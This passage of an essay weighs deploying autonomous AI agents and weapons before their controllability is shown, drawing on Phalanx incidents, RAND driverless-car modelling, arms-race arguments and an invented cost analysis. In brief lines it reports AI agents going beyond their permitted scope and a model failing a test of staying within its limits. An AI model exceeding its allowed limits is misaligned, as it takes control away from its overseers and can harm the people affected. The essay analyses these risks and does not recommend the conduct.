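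But most of these pauses came after agents had already gone where they weren't meant to go. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it resumed its largest training run. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise in February to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that under the new policy it would keep going if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By making pauses depend on its lead, Anthropic openly acknowledged competitive pressure.

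An assessor can learn something about the missing evidence from the shelved release. OpenAI tested whether a model would stay within its limits, and it did not. The failed test is useful, but it supports the critics' view that people can't assume they have control over the newest models.

### Forty years of automated weapons

Defenders of military autonomy can point to weapons that have fired automatically for decades. In 1980, the US Navy began using the Phalanx gun, which can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Many navies now have it, and none has escaped human control for days at a time.

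In 1989, a Phalanx on the USS El Paso fired at a falling target drone during an exercise and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing one person. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a target, but both crew members survived.

This objection is a valid reply to the claim about missing evidence, but only for weapons like Phalanx, which follows fixed rules, fires for seconds at a time and normally has a crew nearby. Phalanx also spends nearly all its time waiting, so its years of service include few real engagements, and the number of engagements is the better measure of how it behaves when it fires. Its record doesn't show how a language-model agent behaves in its second week of operation. The objection also doesn't address the claim about pressure, because navies bought Phalanx for a specific threat and had plenty of time to test it.

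### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying adoption can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND report, modelled several hundred possible futures for driverless cars. It compared allowing the cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives than early use, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the model, the early cars prevented some deaths immediately, and experience on the road helped developers improve them.

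The argument is against the critics' underlying norm that control must be proven before use. If human drivers kill people every day, insisting on near-perfect proof can be more dangerous than allowing use without it. One can make this argument while accepting that organisations feel pressure and that evidence is missing.

But the argument assumes that the cars are already 10% safer, which itself has to be shown. Showing it from deaths alone would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated for cars that are 20% safer, because halving the difference in safety quadruples the distance required. Developers can get an answer sooner by using injuries and smaller crashes, as Waymo has done.

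The comparison also works best when failures are small and separate. A driverless car that makes a mistake usually harms a few people, and the company can correct the fleet before the next crash. A grid controller's first serious failure might affect a whole region. With weapons, soldiers may die because a good system arrives late or because a bad one attacks them. A fair comparison has to count both kinds of death, including those from friendly fire by human crews today.

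### Rivals that won't wait

The January strategy describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. If China or Russia fields autonomous weapons first, a careful American test programme could leave US troops facing them without an equivalent. This objection accepts that there is pressure to adopt early and gives a reason to yield to it. It doesn't supply the missing evidence that American systems would stay controllable over long periods, for example that a drone would still obey a recall order.

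*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build an AI with human-level general abilities isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in their model that a country that has fallen behind often doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This holds when the two countries are only moderately hostile or when the one behind isn't very capable. The case for adopting early because of a rival is harder to dismiss when both countries are capable and bitterly hostile.

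Even then, the length of the delay matters. The full-length runs for a 14-day role take six weeks with 100 copies. A rival is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage in that time, and engineers can continue other work. A rival might gain one during a ten-year test. An army at war might reasonably use a jammer or a supply drone after much less testing, especially if failures are easy to contain.

### An illustrative decision

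Suppose an operator must choose between putting a supply agent into full service now and spending another year on tests. All the figures here are invented:

- Waiting a year costs $120 million in lost benefits.
- A serious loss of control would cost $5 billion.
- The tests would lead to repairs that prevent half of such events.

Let p be the chance of a serious loss of control over the agent's whole service life if the operator doesn't wait. Waiting saves 0.5 × p × $5 billion on average, so it pays if

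p > 120 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 4.8%.

An engineer who believes p is 1% would expect the operator's $120 million to avoid an average loss of $25 million, while one who believes p is 10% would expect it to avoid an average loss of $250 million. They disagree about the decision only because they disagree about p, which nobody has measured.

The year of tests wouldn't settle the argument. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 4.8%, the operator would need 61 complete service lives without a serious loss of control. Even one complete service life without a failure would rule out only values of p above 95%. The benefit of the year comes from the faults that testers find and repair, so the operator should also ask what reason there is to expect the tests to prevent half of all events. If they prevented only a tenth, waiting would be worthwhile only when p exceeded 24%.

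The threshold also depends on the role. If the delay cost $1.2 billion because troops were short of supplies in a war, p would have to exceed 48% to justify waiting. If a loss of control could cost $50 billion, a 0.48% chance would be enough. The Pentagon's statement that slowness is the greater risk could therefore be right for a jammer at a base under attack and wrong for an armed vessel on a long crossing, though the January memo applies it to both.

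The operator could also choose reversible, limited use, in which the agent spends the first year handling only shipments that people can cancel or recall while testing continues. Suppose this keeps 60% of the benefit, so the operator gives up $48 million that year instead of $120 million. A loss of control then has the same probability p but costs only $200 million, because staff can undo most of it. Full service begins after that year, with the same repairs as after a year of waiting. The table shows the average cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

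| Chance p | Full use now | Wait a year | Limited use, then full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 145 | 75 |
| 3% | 150 | 195 | 129 |
| 4.8% | 240 | 240 | 178 |
| 10% | 500 | 370 | 318 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1,120 | 1,128 |

Limited use is the cheapest choice whenever p is between about 2.1% and 36%, so someone who believes p is 3% and someone who believes it is 30% can agree on what to do next.

That agreement depends on the work being as reversible as the operator thinks. If a loss of control during the limited year cost $2 billion instead of $200 million, limited use would never be the cheapest choice. At 4.8%, for instance, it would cost $264 million on average, against $240 million for either alternative. The operator can test how reversible the work is before starting, by having the agent send real shipments to the wrong places and timing how long staff take to get them back.
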